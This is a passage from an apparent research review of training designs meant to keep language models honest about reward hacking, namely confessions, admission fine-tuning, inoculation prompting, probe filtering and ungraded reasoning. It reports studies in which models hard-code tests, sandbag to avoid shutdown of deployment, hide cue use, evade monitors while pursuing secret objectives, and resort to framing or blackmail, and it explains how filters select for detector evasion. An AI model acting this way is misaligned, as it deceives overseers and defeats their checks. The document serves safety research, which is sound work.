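The variety of tests matters more than their number. With the invented test described above, three independent negative results would lower the probability of retention from 50% to about 7%. But suppose that 20% of retained knowledge is stored in a way that none of the tests can detect, while each test still detects 60% of retained knowledge overall. Three negative results would then leave the probability of retention at about 20%, and more tests that miss the same knowledge would not reduce it.

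When no such comparison model exists, auditors have to rely more on how the audited model was trained. If the developer filtered the material out before training, there is reason to expect that the model lacks it, and recovery tests check whether the filter missed anything. If the developer only trained the model to stop giving the answers, the starting assumption should be that the model still has the knowledge.

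The developer can at most show that the model does not cheat when cheating would help it, and this requires hidden tests on many kinds of task, including new ones.

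## Trials of rewards that do not punish disclosure

Auditing would be easier if training did less to encourage concealment. A penalty on disclosure can favour hiding when cheating earns more reward and the monitor can miss it, so researchers have tried several designs that remove the penalty, reduce the reward for cheating or make cheating easier to detect.

| Design | Reward rule | Effect on the incentive to hide |
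|---|---|---|
| Confession | The answer earns the task reward, and a separate report earns a reward for honesty | Admitting a cheat costs nothing |
| Training to admit | The model learns from examples of admission, and later rewards ignore admissions | No penalty, and a starting point that favours disclosure |
| Inoculation prompting | The reward stays the same, but the training prompt permits the cheat | No penalty, and no broken instruction to hide |
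| Filtering | Flagged responses do not count towards learning | No direct push against flagged text, but evading the detector still pays |
| Repaired task reward | Only honest work earns the reward | Cheating no longer pays |
| Ungraded reasoning | Only the answer counts | Admitting a cheat in the reasoning has no direct cost |

### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a second output that a model writes after its answer, when a system message asks for it. This confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, judges whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts. A separate reward model grades the confession for honesty alone. If a is the answer and c the confession, the two rewards are

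answer reward = T(a)

confession reward = H(c, a)

The confession never affects T, so a model that cheats and admits it keeps the reward for the cheat and also earns the honesty reward.

In the worked example, this corresponds to a penalty weight of zero. Open cheating scores 0.95, higher than hidden cheating (0.85) but also higher than honest work (0.55). Confessions can expose cheating without giving the model any reason to stop. OpenAI accepts this and presents confessions as a tool for monitoring and diagnosis.

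OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke reward hacking, scheming and instruction violations. On average, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That percentage includes cases where the model behaved well, so it does not show how often the model confessed when it misbehaved. The model would have failed to confess 22% of its misbehaviour if it misbehaved in 20% of cases, but 5.5% if it misbehaved in 80%.

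A second experiment used a judge that was bad at counting words. One prompt asked for sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to print "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length, and the judge became less accurate at grading the answers. The same judge also graded the confessions, but they became more accurate, until the model was admitting nearly all its failures.

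In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that telling the truth is usually the easiest way to earn the confession reward. Let v be the chance that the judge accepts an honest confession, and d the chance that it accepts a false denial. Honesty earns more reward on average whenever v is greater than d. Even if the judge accepts half of all false denials, honesty still earns more as long as the judge accepts more than half of honest confessions. An honest confession is also easy to check, because it points to the fault.

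The weakness of this argument is that d may grow as models improve. To reject a false claim that an answer has no faults, the judge has to check the whole answer, which it could not do reliably to begin with. If the judge accepts 95% of honest confessions and 97% of false denials, denial earns more reward. The word-count task does not test this case, because the model's failures there were easy to demonstrate. A model could also admit small faults and leave out a serious one.

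Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after training, using a newer version of the method. Training made the model much more likely to admit that bad behaviour had caused it to fail an objective. Its confessions changed little when there was no bad behaviour to admit, so it had not just learned to confess every time. Most of the failures in OpenAI's original trial came from confusion about the instructions or mistakes the model had not noticed.

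The results were worse on a sandbagging test, where the model had a reason to score below 50% because a higher score would stop its deployment. In many borderline cases, the trained model admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not explicitly give that reason, which is what a developer looking for hidden aims most needs to know.

Barak and colleagues also gave confessions to the monitors from *Monitoring Monitorability*. In many cases a monitor did worse with a confession than with the chain of thought, though confessions sometimes improved its score. Many of these tests check whether a hint influenced the answer, which is not quite what a confession covers. Confessions may also miss faults that nobody thought to ask about. But they still worked when the model answered without a chain of thought, which will matter more as models reason more internally.

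The two rewards are separate, but the same weights produce both outputs, so training the confession could still change the answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of added weights that is off while the main model works. Training the adapter cannot alter the main model's behaviour.

### Training a model to admit what it did

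Confession training rewards admission during reinforcement learning. Verbalisation fine-tuning, described by Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, teaches the habit of admission beforehand, in the hope that it lasts.

Turpin and colleagues used multiple-choice questions with cues that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured it. When Llama 3.1 8B followed a cue without mentioning it, a second model rewrote the reasoning to acknowledge the cue's influence. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on examples with two kinds of cue, then used reinforcement learning with seven kinds. They rewarded the wrong answer whenever a cue was present, whether or not Llama mentioned the cue.

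They measured undetected cheating as

(1 − share of cue-driven answers that admit it) × share of answers driven by a cue

The table shows results for the five cues not used in fine-tuning. The comparison method, consistency training, teaches a model to ignore cues.

| Training before reinforcement learning | Admission rate before | Admission rate after | Undetected cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
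| None | 8% | 11% | 88% |
| Consistency training | 4% | 1% | 99% |
| Verbalisation fine-tuning | 43% | 94% | 6% |

Before reinforcement learning, consistency training looked best, with 2.5% undetected cheating compared with 6% for verbalisation. But after training with the faulty reward, all three models followed the cues at least 99% of the time, and the consistency-trained model, which had been trained to ignore cues, almost never admitted it. A developer who compared the methods only before reinforcement learning would have chosen the wrong one.

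The admission rate more than doubled during reinforcement learning, although nobody rewarded admission. Turpin and colleagues suggest that once a model tends to mention cues, it can easily reach the rewarded answer by reasoning about a cue, so training reinforces mentioning the cue along with using it. They also tested three cues that they had left out of the reinforcement learning as well. The rate of undetected cheating on those cues was 15%, compared with 63% without verbalisation training.

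The obvious objection is that the model still cheated. Turpin and colleagues add that a model trained to discuss exploits in its reasoning may discover some it would otherwise have missed, particularly on tasks that need written reasoning. They suggest using the model's admissions to find and fix flaws in the reward, and warn that penalising those admissions would restore the incentive to hide exploits.

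The admissions also became more automatic. Early in reinforcement learning, the model distinguished answers driven by a cue from other answers with a balanced accuracy of 77%. Later it claimed to follow a cue almost every time, and balanced accuracy fell to 57%. This was a good strategy in the experiment because nearly all its answers to cued questions did follow the cue by then, but it could produce many false alarms on ordinary tasks.

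A model's habit of admitting failure may also be fragile when training does not reward it. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) started with a small Qwen model that often admitted failing at arithmetic puzzles. They repeated the same reinforcement learning 20 times, rewarding only correct solutions. Across the runs, the share of puzzles solved ranged from 34% to 49%, while the share of failures admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. The standard deviation of the admission rate was 3.9 times that of the success rate.

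The reward let admission rates drift but did not consistently lower them, and the average fell only from 68% to 63%. Ten runs that continued from the same halfway point and differed only in random sampling ended with admission rates between 11% and 88%. Changing how the computer grouped its calculations, which altered only rounding errors, also had a large effect. Use of a harmless stock phrase drifted in the same way when no rule governed it, but became almost perfectly stable when a marker in the prompt determined when to use the phrase.

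Feng and colleagues made admission more consistent by adding a KL penalty only on failed responses in the correct format. The penalty reduced the success rate in the small models but slightly raised it in the 7-billion-parameter models. One successful run of verbalisation fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that the next will succeed, and developers should measure admission in each run.

### Reporting errors and hidden aims

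Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tested whether training a model to admit simple mistakes would also lead it to admit secret objectives. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which the assistant answered a school-level question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer was correct.

Li and colleagues then gave the model tasks with a hidden objective in the system prompt and an instruction to keep it confidential. In one task, it had to arrange a day trip while secretly sharing the user's location. When questioned afterwards, the original model always denied having a hidden objective. The fine-tuned model reliably admitted it. Its answers identified hidden objectives with an F1 of 0.98, and it falsely confessed in at most 1% of cases. Questioning the fine-tuned model recovered 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task, while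 questioning the original model recovered none.

The fine-tuned model carried out the hidden objectives and evaded a monitor about as often as before. Like confessions, this training affected only what the model disclosed afterwards.

When Li and colleagues trained only the admissions and not the wrong answers before them, questioning the model recovered no details. Apparently the model had to learn to admit mistakes it would make itself. In another version, they used hard questions on which the model was confidently wrong. Training it to state the truth about those answers mostly failed to make it honest about hidden objectives. Training it to report what it believed worked much better.

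The hidden objectives in this trial were given as instructions, so the model may have become less obedient as well as more honest. When system and user instructions conflicted, the fine-tuned model followed the system instructions 61% of the time, down from 72% before fine-tuning. Li and colleagues think this drop in obedience contributed to the result but was probably not the main cause. They also caution that a model may be unable to describe an aim it acquired in training.

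Later work makes that limitation look less severe. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) tested models that had acquired broad behaviours from narrow training examples. On models trained to tell obvious lies, 420 of 500 self-reports correctly described the general behaviour, while a rival method produced no such reports. The rival method did better on models trained on examples about German cities.

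Asking an ordinary model how it would behave is much less useful. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), direct self-reports based on a description of a situation had an average correlation of 0.04 with actual behaviour and understated harmful behaviour. Asking which of two situations was more likely to produce the behaviour raised the correlation to 0.22. Confessing is easier because it concerns something the model has just done.

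### Permitting the behaviour during training

Training on one kind of bad behaviour can make a model behave badly in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. Inoculation prompting tries to stop this spread by asking for the bad behaviour during training. If x is the ordinary prompt, y the bad response and x′ the prompt with an added request for that behaviour, training raises

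log π(y|x′)

instead of log π(y|x). The developer then removes the request before releasing the model.

One plausible reason this helps is that the request already makes the bad response likely, so training has less to change. For example, if the request raises a token's probability π from 0.01 to 0.60, the push on that token, 1 − π, falls from 0.99 to 0.40.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found results consistent with this in *Inoculation Prompting*. In four of their five cases, prompts that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training generally suppressed it better afterwards, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. The fifth case used a base model that did not follow the instructions.

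In their main coding experiment, Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned that base model, a 7-billion-weight Qwen, entirely on programs that hard-coded the visible test. Adding a request for such programs to the training prompts made the final model cheat less and write more correct solutions when prompted without the request. Unrelated instructions worked much less well. The method can be sensitive to wording. On a task about agreeing with users' mistakes, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked far better than telling it to "respond" that way.

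These experiments used fixed examples, while reward hacking usually arises in reinforcement learning. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, following an Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025). Models that learned to cheat became more willing to frame a colleague or to use blackmail against a planned monitoring system. When the prompt described cheating as acceptable, models still cheated, but they scored about as well on these tests of wider behavior as models that had never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny note that another replication, by Golechha and colleagues (2026), found no measurable benefit from such a prompt.

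They also tried giving permission earlier, by training on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then spoke favourably of hacking, even when challenged, but its statements were a poor guide to how learning to hack would change it. After it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to cheat without training on the documents.

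The strongest objection to inoculation is that the unwanted behaviour is suppressed rather than absent. Tan and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, found that a prompt such as "You are evil" easily brought back the behaviour they had inoculated against. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Conditional misalignment* that much more innocent prompts could also bring it back.

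In one of their experiments, GPT-4.1 learned to answer personal questions as Adolf Hitler would when the questions used a certain format. Without inoculation, it gave its name as Hitler in 31% of replies to questions in that format. Inoculating it by training with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" usually reduced this rate to zero or near zero. Restoring the prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%, and even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often brought the persona back.

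Dubiński and colleagues thought that training models on their own responses, as reinforcement learning does, might prevent this. They trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong trivia answers. When they restored the inoculation prompt, the model gave misaligned replies to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time if it had learned from its own answers and 21.6% if it had learned from another model's. Prompts similar or opposite to the inoculation prompt no longer triggered misalignment in the model trained on its own answers. The same approach helped a DeepSeek model but not a Qwen model. Adding reasoning to the training examples also reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

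Several methods try to make the trigger harder to reach:

- *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) mixes in clean examples without the request. In all 36 comparisons with prompts that did not ask for the bad behaviour, less of it appeared than with ordinary inoculation, though three of the differences could be chance.
- *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) restores the inoculation prompt and trains the model to give the answers it gives without it.
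- Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, replace the request with a new token that users cannot type, and remove the token before release.

The new removable token worked on reckless sports advice and reward hacking, but failed on harassment and on agreement with users' mistakes. After training on the sports advice, a Qwen model gave misaligned replies 32% of the time when users typed the inoculation prompt from the clean-examples method, but 0.1% of the time when training had used the removable token.

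Africa and Holmes describe the result as hiding the behaviour rather than deleting it. When they used a model's weights to search for a prompt that triggered the behaviour, they recovered much of it in two of three models. A method based on gradient routing left less of the behaviour behind but also preserved less of the useful training in two models. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) likewise found that an inoculation token used earlier in training left a trigger, and that English synonyms often activated it.

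Inoculation may still be worthwhile when a developer cannot fix the reward, because it reduces bad behaviour under ordinary prompts. According to Africa and Holmes, Anthropic used inoculation in high-risk parts of Claude Opus 4.6's training and as a backup for Claude Mythos Preview. A developer who uses it should test the model with prompts that resemble the inoculation prompt, including ones with the opposite meaning.

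### Discarding flagged responses

A developer can also use a detector to choose which responses the model learns from. *Drop the Act* (2026) does this with a probe that estimates how far a model's reasoning is only for show. If the average score p̄ reaches a threshold τ, the response earns no reward and causes no update. For the others, the size of the update depends on

(r − group average) / group standard deviation

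Suppose a model writes four responses. Three are correct, but the probe flags two of those, so the rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so training pushes the unflagged correct response up by about 1.7 and the wrong one down by about 0.6, and does not push the flagged ones in either direction. The unflagged correct response gets the same 1.7 whether its reasoning is sound or merely evades the probe.

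A filter therefore still selects for responses that evade the detector. If a flagged response simply earns nothing, the average reward becomes

R = T(1 − q)

In the worked example, hidden cheating then earns a reward of 0.81, honest work 0.54 and open cheating 0.10. The developer cannot make honest work earn the most by increasing a weight, as they could with a penalty. Honest work earns the most only if the detector catches more than 36% of hidden cheating.

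The trials had mixed results. In Fel and colleagues' number puzzle, discarding responses that opened the forbidden file prevented cheating in only one of three runs, and penalties did better. Wong and colleagues found that discarding responses did not help when the detector was a language model. Light penalties, however, did not stop cheating, and when the penalty was proportional to the probe's score, 40% of runs at the heaviest setting collapsed into giving only incorrect responses.

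Wong and colleagues had more success when they combined filtering with other changes. In a medical task, patients suggested a diagnosis that was wrong half the time, and the reward gave partial credit for agreeing with them. A more sensitive probe, easier questions and filtering together cut false agreement by 22.4 percentage points, to about the level of a model trained without that loophole. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points. In a biography-writing task, a similar combination reduced invented facts by only 9 points. The probe caught 68% of fabrications in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during reinforcement learning.

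Better detectors might help. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) looks for cheating in gradients, the changes that training on a response would make to the model's weights. But the same selection pressure applies to any detector if some cheats escape it and training continues long enough.

Developers can avoid some of that pressure by filtering examples before reinforcement learning begins, since the model has no chance to adapt to the filter. *Countdown-Code* (2026) removed cheating examples from the initial fine-tuning data, and cheating stayed near zero throughout the reinforcement learning that followed. Penalties during reinforcement learning also worked well, and both methods preserved honest performance better than inoculation did. This is a counterexample to a general rule against penalties, but the researchers could check whether a program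 had solved the task, so the penalty fell on cheating itself, whether or not the model admitted it. Such a check removes much of the incentive to hide cheating.

### Repairing the task reward

If cheating gets no more reward than honest work, the model gains nothing by hiding it. The most direct way to do this is to close the loopholes. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports that, during training, coding agents found reference solutions in a project's Git history, which records past changes, or downloaded them from the internet. The developers disabled Git commands and hid the history. Jose and Stastny trained models in a fully repaired version of their coding environment, and these models did not show the rise in wider misalignment that came with cheating.

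Developers can close a loophole without relying on the model's honesty, but they have to know that it exists. Confessions and written reasoning can help them find it. Using an admission to fix the loophole is safer than penalizing the model for it, because the fix removes the opportunity to cheat without discouraging the model from reporting the next loophole.

When developers cannot edit the reward directly, they can try to separate its good and bad parts. *IR³* (2026) estimates one component that reflects the intended goal and another that reflects exploitable features. Its simplest method trains the model on the first component alone, which removes the reward for exploiting those features. Another subtracts the second component as a penalty, and a third raises the penalty automatically whenever measured hacking exceeds a limit. Both of these penalties could again encourage concealment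 if the model found a form of hacking that the estimate missed, and the automatic penalty would weaken as hacking became hidden.

Developers can also increase the reward that models get for honest work. Wong and colleagues replaced some of their coding problems with easier ones, which raised the model's initial success rate from 20% to 49%. Without any monitor, the share of runs that ended in cheating fell from 100% to 60%. In the runs that still did, cheating began about 70 training steps later on average. In the worked example, raising the honest score from 0.55 to 0.80 would lower the penalty weight needed for honest work to outscore hidden cheating from 7.5 to 1.25. The drawback is that a model has less to learn from easy problems once it has mastered them.

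### Leaving the reasoning ungraded

Most of these designs are compatible with the simpler policy of rewarding only the answer and never penalising what the model writes in its reasoning. This removes the direct incentive to hide a plan in the reasoning, which stays available as a check on the model. The policy takes little extra work, though the accidents at Anthropic and OpenAI show that developers have to verify that their graders have no access to the reasoning.

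The policy does not guarantee informative reasoning. Training pressure on answers can also affect the reasoning that precedes them, and one proposed remedy is to have a separate model write each. Models can also stay silent without any pressure to do so, as Turpin and colleagues' untreated model mostly did. Feng and colleagues' results suggest that a behaviour the reward ignores may differ greatly between training runs.

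Developers could do better by rewarding informative reasoning than by leaving reasoning ungraded. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues' bonus for informative reasoning improved monitoring in small models, even alongside a penalty. But a mistake in such a reward could damage the text that developers would use to notice the mistake. For now, it seems wiser to leave the reasoning of frontier models ungraded by default and to reward honesty in a separate report. Developers could then try rewards for informative reasoning on smaller copies, using hidden tests to check whether the reasoning still reveals what the model does.
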